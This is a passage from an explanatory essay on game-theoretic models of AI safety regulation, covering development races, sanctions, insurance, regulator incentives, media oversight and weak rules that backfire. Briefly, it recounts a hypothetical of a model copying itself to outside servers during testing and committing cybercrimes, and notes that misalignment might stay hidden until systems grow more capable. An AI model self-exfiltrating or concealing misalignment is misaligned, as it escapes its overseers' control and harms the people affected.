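| Risk to a Fast developer | Better for developers as a group | What spreads without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Fast | Fast |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Fast |
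| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Only the middle band of risk needs regulation. Suppose the risk is 60% and B/W is 100. Two Safe developers get 50 each and two Fast ones get 30 each, but a Fast developer with a Safe rival gets 60, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 67% risk, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, where mutual Safe and mutual Fast are both equilibria. Imitation favours mutual Fast up to 78% and mutual Safe beyond that.

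With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single Fast developer is enough to take the prize from all the others. The lower threshold does not change.

### Why the dangerous end regulates itself

The three bands resemble the easy, middle and hard cases, but the high-risk band is a middle case in which carelessness is nearly always ruinous. Careful work never fails in Han and colleagues' model, whereas in the hard case even careful work mostly fails.

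When a Fast developer fails, it loses only its own earnings, while the others carry on and copy whoever is doing well. That is why safety spreads without a regulator. If one Fast developer's failure could destroy everyone, careful developers would suffer too, and none would survive to learn from it.

Han and colleagues also examined shared disasters, in which a Safe developer can lose its earnings when its Fast rival fails. The two thresholds did not change, but a Safe developer with a Fast rival has already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing left to lose. The model counts only forgone earnings as losses, whereas a catastrophe in the worked game leaves each developer with a payoff of −2. We can therefore infer little from the model's result about disasters that do more than bankrupt the companies involved.

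The low-risk band, where a safety rule does harm, depends on two further assumptions. The first is that only developers' payoffs count as social welfare. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by ten times the value of the prize, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to 3%. The second is that payoffs are measured per round, which makes finishing a third sooner as good as winning a prize 1.5 times as large. If we instead count each prize once, however long the race took, both developers choosing Safe is better than both choosing Fast at any risk above zero, and the low-risk band disappears. The argument that regulation suppresses useful innovation therefore depends on how valuable it is to get the technology early.

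### Short and long races

Han and colleagues call a race short if the prize outweighs what developers earn along the way. In the model, an inspector may catch a Fast developer and take away its earnings for that round. This has almost no effect in a short race. Even if the developer also loses its market earnings in every later round, it can still win the prize, and the thresholds stay the same. A penalty matters in a short race only if it reduces the developer's speed or its chance of keeping the prize.

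In a long race, everyday earnings matter more than the prize, and the conflict between private and common interest can reverse. Suppose b is 4, c is 1 and there are no inspections. Two Safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two Fast ones earn 2 each if they avoid disaster, so developers as a group do better with Fast as long as the risk of disaster is below 50%. But a conditional strategy, which starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move, can drive out Fast once the risk passes 25%, because a Fast developer gains an advantage over it for only one round, while conditional developers stay Safe with each other. Between 25% and 50%, developers are more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking.

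That conclusion is fragile because it depends on who loses earnings in a disaster. In the model, a conditional developer that switches to Fast in retaliation keeps all its earnings, while its rival risks losing everything. If a disaster instead wipes out both developers' earnings, the conditional strategy spreads only when the risk exceeds 50%, and the gap between the two thresholds closes.

A race that is short in this sense can still take many years. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, expected AI that can do anything people do to take very long, and self-driving cars safer than the average driver to arrive much sooner. But even a race of a thousand rounds is short if each round earns 4 and winning is worth a million. Institutions can also change the kind of race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all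 races, and mentions joint safety testing and a "Windfall Clause" for sharing extraordinary profits as ways to make cooperation more attractive.

### Sanctions and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful developers that can change their rivals' speed. A developer might slow a careless rival by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up a careful one by sharing staff and knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

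If a sanction slows the punisher and the offender equally and is strong enough to stop both, punishing spreads whenever the risk is above 33%, so the whole middle band becomes safe. The sanction works even though it also stops the punisher, because a Fast developer can't win the prize without finishing.

Developers can punish too much when a sanction slows them much less than it slows their rival. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 from a Fast rival, its own speed drops from 1 to 0.7 and the rival's drops from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Punishing is then an advantage even when the risk is close to zero, and it spreads through the low-risk range, where developers would have been better off with Fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

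A rewarding developer does better than a Fast one if

p > 1 − (1 + g − k) / (3s)

where g is the speed that a reward adds for the recipient and k is the speed that it costs the giver. If g is 3 and k is 1.5, the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. But rewards are hard to sustain, because a Safe developer that accepts them and gives none does better still. Rewarders displace Fast developers, free-riders displace rewarders, and Fast developers can then displace the free-riders. In the low-risk band this cycle leads back to Fast, so rewards do not suppress useful speed. In the middle band, sanctions reduce carelessness at least as much as rewards do, except where rewards are costly to give but bring the recipient far more than they cost.

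Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows the risk, and sanctions when it is clearly high. This advice makes sense if needless caution does about as much harm as a disaster that caution would have prevented. In the worked game it does far less harm, so the regulator should impose the safety rule even though it will probably prove unnecessary.

### Promises that developers may refuse

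A regulator could also punish only developers that break an agreement. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race before which two developers can agree to choose Safe. If one then chooses Fast, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A developer can also refuse to agree and choose Fast without penalty, but a partner that would have kept the agreement will then choose Fast too.

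A developer that refuses an agreement can't win easily against rivals that wanted one, because those rivals then choose Fast too. When its rivals are willing to make agreements, a developer is therefore choosing between mutual Safe and mutual Fast. With a risk of 60%, two developers that keep an agreement get 50 each, minus the cost of arranging it, while one that refuses gets only 30 against a rival that wanted an agreement. (It would still get 60 against a developer that is Safe without any agreement, a strategy the model also allows.) If we ignore the cost of arranging them, agreements should displace refusal once the risk passes 33%, which is also where they begin to benefit developers as a group.

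In the simulations, developers that openly refuse agreements and choose Fast dominate when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle band of risk, most developers make agreements and punish those who break them. At higher risks, most are Safe without promising anything. The regulator doesn't have to know the risk in advance, since developers decide for themselves whether to make agreements. But if sanctions are weak, some developers will promise to be Safe and then choose Fast.

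The scheme is much less attractive if a careless developer can harm everyone. A very optimistic developer could refuse to promise, and its rivals would then drop their own precautions, adding to the danger. Letting developers refuse is acceptable in Han and colleagues' model because those that do risk only their own earnings.

### Do people respond to the risk?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a version of this race on 338 people. The maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds ran half of that risk. A simplified evolutionary model predicted that raising the maximum from 60% to 90% would favour players who open with Safe over those who open with Unsafe, but the frequency of Unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups. The best predictor of an Unsafe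 choice was that the rival had just made one. The model fitted the results best when payoffs only weakly guided its simulated players, who often chose at random.

The experiment suggests that a larger penalty may change conduct less than the theory implies. But the setback it used was an unusual penalty, because it could affect only a player who won or tied. A player who finished behind kept all earlier earnings, however many Unsafe choices it had made (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). The players who were behind, who were the most tempted to take risks, therefore had the least to fear. A fine for each Unsafe choice might have restrained them more.

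Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race. The models played very differently from one another, and a model could recall the rules well but calculate expected payoffs badly. So such simulations are a poor guide to how companies would respond to a fine.

### Penalties that nobody can collect

The regulator in the worked game collects its fine before anyone knows how the system turns out, whereas courts usually award damages after harm occurs. A company cannot pay more than it has, and lawyers call it "judgment-proof" if its assets would not cover the damages it might owe.

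Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and each year its system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage. Precautions that cut this chance to 0.2% would reduce the expected harm from $500 million to $100 million a year, so society should want them if they cost less than $400 million a year. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so the precautions would reduce its own expected loss from $100 million to $20 million a year, and it will spend at most $80 million a year on them. Making it liable for $500 billion would not change this, because it still could not pay more than $10 billion.

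If an accident killed everyone, there would be no court or claimants left, so the expected payment would be zero however severe the law. In the worked game, a developer that causes a catastrophe already loses the prize and suffers its share of the harm. Adding an uncollectable fine changes none of the payoffs in the table, so both developers still choose Fast.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives further reasons why companies may take too little care, including overconfident founders and the expectation of a government bailout. However, precautions effectively cost a nearly insolvent company less, because the money might otherwise go to its victims, so the company could even spend too much on safety. Trout notes that this effect matters little for rare disasters, and cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of companies taking less care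 when they could not pay for the harm.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposes making developers insure against damages they could not pay. An insurer charges a premium every year, so the developer pays for the risk before any accident happens. In the example above, a fair premium for full cover would be $500 million without the precautions and $100 million with them. Taking the precautions would save the developer $400 million, which is what they are worth to society.

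The law has to require this insurance, because a company gains nothing by insuring against a debt it could never be made to pay. But a developer may worry less about accidents once someone else will pay for them, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to overcome this, for example by leaving part of each loss with the developer, inspecting its work, or refusing to cover unsafe practices.

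Insurers sometimes fail at this. Trout cites cases in which they set prices too low to win market share, or encouraged box-ticking and secrecy that protected customers from lawsuits without preventing accidents. For AI, Trout proposes several conditions:

- Premiums must fall when a developer takes more care, which requires the insurer to be able to see that care.
- A single specialised insurer should cover the few leading developers. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.
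- Cover should concentrate on catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies usually exclude.
- A developer must not be allowed to use a pure captive, an insurer that it owns itself, because the risk would then never leave the company.

A single insurer has no competitor to undercut, and it keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout also favours rules that make developers liable without proof of fault, because insurers have sometimes helped customers avoid liability through legal manoeuvres.

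Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the idea, though the company did not fund the research. The paper acknowledges that pricing the risk would be difficult. It also limits the proposal to accidents, because a company cannot insure itself against harm it does deliberately.

Even if all of these conditions hold, insurance premiums would not reflect the largest risks. Trout counts an accident as catastrophic if it does more than $100 million of damage, far less than the disasters in most of the race models. An insurer's assets are also limited, and it has no reason to charge for a loss so large that it would never have to pay. Insurance could still reduce the danger indirectly. In one of Trout's examples, a model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.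 An insurer would have to pay for that, so it would want developers to keep their systems contained, and the same containment might prevent something worse. But no premium would include the cost of human extinction, so a penalty meant to deter it has to apply to what developers do beforehand.

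## Will the regulator enforce its rules?

A penalty for careless development is effective only if someone checks how developers work. In the worked game, the regulator always checks, and the game leaves out whether the regulator gains anything by doing so. Real agencies have budgets to protect, and governments may delegate inspections to profit-seeking private auditors.

### An inspector with no reason to inspect

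*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations: users, developers and regulators. A user adopts an AI system or refuses it. A developer chooses Safe, which here means following the rules, or Fast, which means breaking them. A regulator enforces the rules or cuts corners. As in Han and colleagues' race models, players copy members of their own population who are doing better.

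In the main numerical example, adopting a safe system is worth 4 to the user. Whether or not the system is safe, adoption brings the developer 4 in sales and the regulator 4 in funding, perhaps through a tax on those sales. Choosing Safe costs the developer 0.5, and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. A regulator that enforces catches any Fast developer and fines it 1.5, and imposing the fine costs the regulator another 0.5. An unsafe system gives its user ε times the normal benefit, so the user loses 0.4 if ε is −0.1. The table shows the payoffs when the user adopts.

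| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Cuts corners | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Fast | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fast | Cuts corners | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses, the user gets 0, and the other two lose whatever they spent on safety or enforcement.

A regulator always does better by not enforcing the rules, gaining 0.5 if the developer is Safe and 1 if the developer is Fast. Once regulators stop enforcing, developers get 4 from Fast and 3.5 from Safe, so they choose Fast. Users then refuse to adopt, because 0 is better than −0.4, and everyone ends up with 0. If all regulators had enforced the rules, each would have got 3.5. Users in this version cannot tell which regulators enforce, so a regulator that does gives up the 0.5 or 1 and earns no extra trust.

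A larger fine does not help, because a fine of 150 deters nobody if no regulator collects it. If unsafe AI is somewhat useful, with ε at 0.2, users get a payoff of 0.8 from it and keep adopting it. Developers then sell unsafe systems indefinitely, and regulators receive their funding without enforcing anything.

### Paying regulators for results

One remedy is for the government to reward a regulator whenever it catches a Fast developer whose system people are using. If all users adopt, enforcement pays when

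(share of developers choosing Fast) × (reward − cost of imposing the fine) > cost of enforcement

With a reward of 2, regulators benefit from enforcing if more than a third of developers are Fast. Developers prefer Safe if more than a third of regulators enforce, because a one-in-three chance of a 1.5 fine cancels the 0.5 they save by being Fast. This produces a cycle in which enforcement makes developers switch to Safe, regulators stop enforcing because there are too few Fast developers to catch, and developers switch back to Fast. Averaged over a full cycle, a third of developers are Fast.

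A reward of 5.5 would cut the share of Fast developers from a third to 10%, but no reward can cut it to zero, because regulators earn the reward only while there are offenders. Doubling the fine would leave the share at a third. The larger fine would deter developers when only a sixth of regulators enforced, so regulators would enforce half as often.

Rewards also depend on users adopting AI. If unsafe AI harms them, they may refuse, which leaves regulators with nobody to catch and no reward to earn. In Alalawi and colleagues' simulations with 100 players of each kind, rewards alone never lead to adoption when unsafe AI harms users (negative ε).

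*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) finds that such rewards fail completely when AI companies can see how good a regulator is before they choose how safely to behave. It models a "regulatory market", in which private regulators compete to oversee the companies. A careful regulator spends 1 more than a careless one and catches unsafe companies 60% of the time, while a careless one never catches any. A flat payment to every regulator has no effect, because careless regulators receive it too. A bounty of 1.2 per catch also fails, because companies behave safely under a careful regulator. The careful regulator therefore earns no bounties and ends up with −1, while a careless one gets 0.

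Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator and taking the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a careful regulator keeps 0.2 after the cost of oversight, and a careless one that misses an unsafe company keeps nothing. This "vigilant" scheme is not perfectly stable, because if companies become safe regardless of who oversees them, a careless regulator keeps the full 1.2. Regulators can then become careless until companies notice. Much larger payments would make regulators careful even where the risk is low, which would slow harmless work.

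### Users who check the regulator's record

The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only if its regulator has a good record. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding. In the example, if all developers are Safe, a regulator gets 3.5 by enforcing and 0 by cutting corners. Unlike a reward for catching offenders, this incentive remains when there are no offenders left. In Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, this remedy leads to adoption, Safe development and enforcement, whether or not unsafe AI harms users.

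This works only if enforcement costs the regulator less than it earns from adoption. If enforcement costs 5, a regulator overseeing Safe developers loses 1 by enforcing. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible, because testing an advanced model takes much the same hardware and experts as building one. They suggest that governments build their own testing capacity or subsidise good evaluators. Enough users must also base their decisions on the regulator's record. Even if every regulator enforces, developers prefer Safe only when more than a third of users do this and the rest refuse AI. Conditional trust can also leave users worse off. If enforcement is too expensive for regulators to carry out and unsafe AI would still be worth 0.8 to users, those who wait for a good regulator get 0 instead.

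According to Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need*, research by TIGTech, a project on trust in technology governance, found that citizens trust governance most when they can see it working, for example when regulators penalise organisations and publish breaches. But a regulator that deters every breach has none to publish, so the most effective regulator might not look the most active.

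If the harm would fall on everyone, users also have less reason to check. One customer's refusal hardly changes the chance of a global catastrophe, and she would suffer in it whether or not she used the product, so a dangerous system that works well is still worth adopting for her. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests, however, that many of the most severe risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. Where that is true, users have a selfish reason to be careful.

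### Journalists as inspectors

Most users cannot inspect a regulator themselves. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth population of journalists and other commentators, who recommend whether to adopt a system. An investigation costs money but always reveals the truth. A commentator who skips it is sometimes wrong. Correct recommendations improve a commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it, so if all users follow the recommendations, investigating pays when

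cost of investigation < (chance of being wrong without it) × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong)

A commentator who gains 1 by being right and loses 1 by being wrong, and who would be wrong half the time without investigating, will spend up to 1 on an investigation. If an investigation cost 5 and the loss from being wrong stayed at 1, the commentator would investigate only if the gain from being right exceeded 9.

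The effect on enforcement depends on whom commentators investigate. If they investigate developers, nobody buys unsafe systems, so a developer gets a payoff of 3.5 from Safe and 0 from Fast. Regulators then have no violations to catch and stop enforcing, but development stays safe because the commentators' investigations still deter developers from choosing Fast. If commentators investigate regulators instead, a regulator that doesn't enforce the rules properly loses its funding, so regulators enforce again. This is the conditional-trust remedy with commentators paid to supply the information, so enforcement must still cost the regulator less than it earns from adoption. The fine must also exceed the developer's cost of being Safe.

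Investigating developers seems better, because it works even when regulation is too expensive. But it requires commentators to find out whether an AI system is actually safe. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, examine what happens when investigations are sometimes wrong and there is no regulator. If every user relies on investigated reports, a developer does better with Safe when

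accuracy > 0.5 × (1 + cost of Safe / developer's gain from adoption)

In the main example, choosing Safe costs the developer a quarter of what it gains from adoption, so reports must be right more than 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Users in Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model can also adopt without checking, which they cannot do in the conditional-trust model. This option brings back the cycle in which good reporting makes products safe, users stop paying for the reporting, developers become careless, and users need the reporting again. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6% led instead to a state in which every developer was unsafe and no user adopted. Populations did escape from that state in simulations where players occasionally tried something new.

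*Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal with the same developer many times and choose how often to check its system's output. Unsafe development can persist or even dominate if penalties are weak, so enforcement is still necessary even when users check.

Publicity sometimes changes what companies do. In May 2024, Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and Google improved the feature after the answer went viral. But anyone could see that the answer was wrong. A reporter would find it much harder to show that a helpful, well-behaved system was misaligned.

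### Language models in the same game

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues gave the three roles to language models. In each game, all the players ran on either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral AI's Mistral Large. The payoffs were those of the example above, with enforcement costing 0.5 or 5, unsafe AI worth −0.4 or 0.8 to the user, and a range of rewards for catching offenders. The players could not communicate, and each game lasted either one round or ten.

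Buscemi and colleagues chart how often each player complied and describe the patterns without giving percentages. The table compares the main patterns in the one-round games with the theory.

| Do users act on the regulator's record? | Cost of enforcement | Theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | Developers are Fast and regulators cut corners | Users mostly refuse, developers vary, and regulators often enforce | Users adopt, developers are Safe and regulators enforce |
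| Yes | Low | Users adopt, developers are Safe and regulators enforce | Much as in theory | Users refuse, developers are Fast and regulators cut corners |
| Yes | High | Little adoption or enforcement | More adoption and compliance than in theory | Users refuse, developers are Fast and regulators cut corners |

Conditional trust made GPT-4o players more trusting and compliant, but it led Mistral Large players to stop cooperating, even when enforcement was cheap.

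Over ten rounds, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o complied often at first and then less and less, while users rarely adopted AI systems. With Mistral Large, adoption and compliance fell at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator. These games had conditional trust and low enforcement costs, conditions under which the theory predicts full cooperation, but in most of them users refused to adopt, developers were Fast and regulators skimped on enforcement.

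Balabanova and colleagues had language models play one-round games with a commentator as the fourth player. Commentators investigated when the gain in reputation was large enough, and developers mostly complied when commentators investigated them. When commentators investigated regulators instead, the regulators still mostly cut corners, contrary to the theory. The prompt listed 64 payoffs and told the model to output only its choice, so it could not work through the problem in writing. Some departures from the theory may therefore be calculation errors, like those Pham and colleagues found when language models played their AI race.

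Such simulations are an inexpensive way to check whether a policy works only if players calculate perfectly, before anyone tries it on people. They may also show how AI agents would act if governments or companies used them in regulation, which was one of Buscemi and colleagues' aims.

Simulations in which language models play the roles are weak evidence about people and firms. A company has shareholders and can lose real money, while a language model playing a regulator loses nothing by choosing badly. Running one model a hundred times is more like interviewing one person a hundred times than surveying a hundred people. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was wary when playing users because its training data reflect the public's limited trust in AI, but they treat such explanations as hypotheses.

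### Good enforcement or good luck?

None of these models includes alignment difficulty. Alalawi and colleagues come closest when they link high enforcement costs to sophisticated technology whose unsafe behaviour is hard to detect. Unknown difficulty probably also weakens both remedies because outsiders would struggle to tell whether a good outcome came from good enforcement or luck, though this is an inference from the models and not a result in any of them.

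Suppose the risks in the worked game were the chances that each new system causes a serious but survivable failure. Developers choose Safe under a careful regulator and Fast under a careless one. An outsider who initially thinks the regulator is equally likely to be careful or careless sees ten systems released without a failure. If everyone knows that alignment is a middle case, the chance of ten releases without a failure is 60% under a careful regulator and 11% under a careless one, so the outsider becomes 85% confident that the regulator is careful. But if the outsider starts with the earlier prior, which makes the easy case 50% likely, that confidence rises only to 59%, because the clean record is mostly evidence that alignment is easy.

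Failures can also mislead users. In the hard case, 91% of systems fail even under a careful regulator, so users who judge regulators by results would abandon one that was doing everything it could.

Rewards have the same weakness. Bova and colleagues' vigilant scheme assumes that the government always discovers when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. If it discovered only half these cases, a careless regulator would keep half its payments on average, and the payment needed to make care worthwhile would rise from 1 to 2. The government might discover even fewer if misalignment stayed hidden until systems became much more capable. If regulators are instead rewarded for catches, and nobody can check whether a blocked system was dangerous, they can collect rewards for blocking harmless ones.

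Outsiders could instead judge regulators by what they do. Alalawi and colleagues suggest registering AI models, so that users know which evaluation applies to which system, and having evaluators publish their planned tests in advance. Journalists can check this conduct more easily than they can check alignment. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a Vox investigation in which a reporter needed only documents to find contract clauses that prevented former OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI then removed the clauses. But a record of thorough testing is reassuring only if the tests can detect misalignment, because otherwise a careful regulator will approve the same misaligned systems as a careless one.

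## Can a weak or partial rule make AI less safe?

Some weak or partial rules could leave AI less safe than no rule at all. Even a regulator that enforces its rules perfectly has to decide how strict they are and whom they bind. Most rules bind only some of the companies that matter. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, but no state can bind every developer in the world. MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, but thinks weaker rules may be easier to pass in the meantime.

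### A rule for the last company in the chain

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a product that two companies build in turn. A generalist makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the generalist, the specialist or both.
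2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist chooses how much to invest in performance and safety.
4. The specialist sees the result and chooses how much to add.
5. The companies sell the product and share the revenue as agreed.

If either company refuses to take part, both get nothing. Penalties are strict enough that nobody sells a product below the floor.

In the simplest version, the companies choose only safety. The generalist reaches safety level g, and the finished product has safety level t. The generalist receives a share δ of the revenue, and each unit of safety adds r to revenue because customers pay more for safer products.

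Generalist's profit = δ × r × t − c₀ × g²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × t − c₁ × (t − g)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company, and the squared terms make each further improvement cost more than the last. Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, each company adds 0.25, the product's safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

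Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to have safety of at least 0.4, which is below its current 0.5. The generalist can now do no safety work, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.4 to sell anything. The generalist then gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost, which is more than it earned before. The specialist is left with 0.2 − 0.16, or 0.04, which is still better than abandoning the product. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4 because the generalist contributes 0.25 less and the specialist contributes only 0.15 more.

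The generalist gains by stopping its safety work if half the floor is worth more than 0.1875, so any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes AI less safe. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. A floor between 0.5 and 2 raises safety, but the generalist does only enough safety work to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. If the floor is above 2, neither company builds anything.

| Rule | Generalist's safety | Specialist adds | Total safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
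|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares the effect to food safety. If restaurants must inspect every ingredient but large suppliers have no duties, the suppliers can relax their own checks.

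The range of floors that backfire depends on how the companies divide the revenue. If the generalist keeps only 20%, the range shrinks to 0.45–0.5, and if it keeps 80%, the range grows to about 0.30–0.5. The companies might also change the split once they know the rule. If they choose the split that maximises their combined profit, a floor of 0.49 gives the generalist about 88% of the revenue. It still invests 0.245, and total safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. With the split chosen this way, floors backfire only above about 0.44. Laufer and colleagues also simulated two fairer ways of bargaining, and some floors backfired under those too.

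The full version of the model includes performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these squared costs, some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever both companies would invest in both qualities without a rule. This holds even if work on performance makes safety cheaper or, up to a limit, more expensive. But the rule cannot backfire if the companies would invest nothing in safety without it, because there is no investment to lose.

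### Floors for both companies

A rule for the generalist alone never backfires in this model. With a floor of 0.5, the generalist can't cut its safety work and the specialist still profits from adding 0.25, so total safety rises to 0.75. But the generalist pays for the whole improvement, and its profit falls to 0.125 while the specialist's rises to 0.3125.

If the regulator also requires the finished product to reach 1, each company earns 0.25, more than it would with no rule. The companies could not achieve this by agreement. If the generalist invested 0.5 because the specialist had promised to add 0.5, the specialist would do better by adding only 0.25. The generalist can foresee this, so it would go back to 0.25 as well. The rule acts as a commitment device, because each company can invest more when it knows that the other must too.

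The companies can benefit even from strict rules. If the regulator sets any required safety total between 0.5 and 1.5 and makes each company responsible for half, both are better off than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some firms call for regulation. This motive differs from that of rivals in a race, because these two companies are partners and each wants the other to do more.

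Setting floors for both companies can still backfire. If the generalist has to reach only 0.1 and the finished product 0.45, the generalist cuts its investment from 0.25 to 0.1 and total safety falls to 0.45. In this example, regulators can rule this out for every possible specialist floor only by setting the generalist's floor to at least 0.25, the amount it would invest without regulation.

### When the cost of safety is unknown

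The costs c₀ and c₁ can roughly stand in for alignment difficulty, which Laufer and colleagues do not discuss. The table shows how the range of floors that backfire changes when the companies share revenue equally and the regulator sets a floor only for the specialist.

| Generalist's cost (c₀) | Specialist's cost (c₁) | Safety with no rule | Floors that backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
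| 2 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1875 to 0.25 |

If safety becomes more expensive for the generalist, the range of floors that backfire narrows, because the generalist would do less safety work even without a rule and so has less to cut. If it becomes more expensive for both, the range shrinks in proportion to the safety they would provide without a rule. The floors that backfire always lie between 75% and 100% of that level.

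A regulator that doesn't know the cost therefore can't predict the effect of a given floor. Suppose it sets a floor of 0.4 for the specialist, and both companies face the same cost.

| Cost of safety | Effect of the floor |
|---|---|
| Below 0.94 | None, because the companies already do much more |
| 0.94 to 1.25 | It backfires |
| 1.25 to 5 | It raises safety to 0.4 |
| Above 5 | Neither company builds the product |

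In this example, the floor backfires if the regulator slightly overestimates how hard safety is. It thinks 0.4 is demanding, but the companies would have done a little more without a rule. Also requiring the generalist to reach 0.2 prevents this however much safety costs, as long as the companies face equal costs and share revenue equally. The regulator then doesn't need to know how hard safety is to keep the rule from backfiring.

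These calculations apply only to the version of the model without performance. For the full version, Laufer and colleagues show that some floors backfire but leave the size and shape of the range to future research. It is therefore unclear how the range moves with alignment difficulty, which cost measures only imperfectly. The model also contains no probability of catastrophe, so it cannot describe a hard case in which a company does a lot of safety work and the system remains almost as dangerous.

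The effect of a rule for specialists also depends on what customers will pay for. A hospital will pay for a system that summarises notes accurately, but it has little reason to pay extra for a smaller chance of global catastrophe. If no customer pays for that and developers have no other reason to work on it, the rule has little alignment work to displace. But leading developers already do some alignment work, partly because a badly behaved model is hard to sell. A rule that let them leave this work to specialists could do real damage, because a company that adapts a model cannot easily find flaws it has inherited. In the game-theoretic model, a unit of safety is equally useful whichever company supplies it. But if only the generalist can align the system, the specialist might satisfy the regulator with filters and human review while the underlying AI model gets worse.

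### A rule that binds one of two rivals

The developers in the worked game are rivals. Suppose the safety rule makes one of them choose Safe, but the regulator can't reach the other. In the middle case, the unregulated developer still does better with Fast, so it wins the race and the risk stays at 20%, while society pays for enforcement.

| Who must choose Safe | Result for society in the middle case | Average result if nobody knows the difficulty |
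|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | −5.08 |
| One developer | −4.3 | −5.38 |
| Both | −1.3 | −4.34 |

The partial rule doesn't reduce the risk here because it changes who wins but not how the winner behaves. It increases the risk if the developer it doesn't bind is worse at safety. Suppose that developer's system has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe if it chooses Fast and 20% if it chooses Safe, while the other developer's figures are still 20% and 5%. With no rule, both choose Fast, each is equally likely to win, and the risk is 22.5%. If the rule binds only the more careful developer, the less careful one wins and the risk rises to 25%. If it binds only the less careful developer, the other wins by choosing Fast and the risk falls to 20%.

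A partial rule does far better when the game is a Stag Hunt. The middle case becomes one if Fast carries a 22% risk instead of 20%. Binding one of the two developers then leads the other to be careful too, and the risk falls from 22% to 5%, the same as if the rule bound both. This works only if the free developer sees that its rival is bound and believes that Fast is that risky.

A partial rule also helps if the loser of the race still finishes its system and can cause a catastrophe with it. In the middle case, two Fast developers then together create a 36% risk of catastrophe, while one Safe and one Fast developer create a 24% risk. The partial rule gains society 2.1 after the cost of enforcement, compared with 4.95 for a rule that binds both developers. Whether a national rule is worth having while other countries refuse to act therefore depends partly on whether the loser can also cause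 a catastrophe.

### Comply, evade or withdraw

In the models above, a developer bound by a rule cannot escape it. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes a game in which companies can. A government regulates what companies do within its borders. Each company then complies, withdraws from the market or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity to a more permissive country while still selling to the original customers. If companies evade the rule, the government can tolerate it, spend more on enforcement or extend its law to activities abroad.

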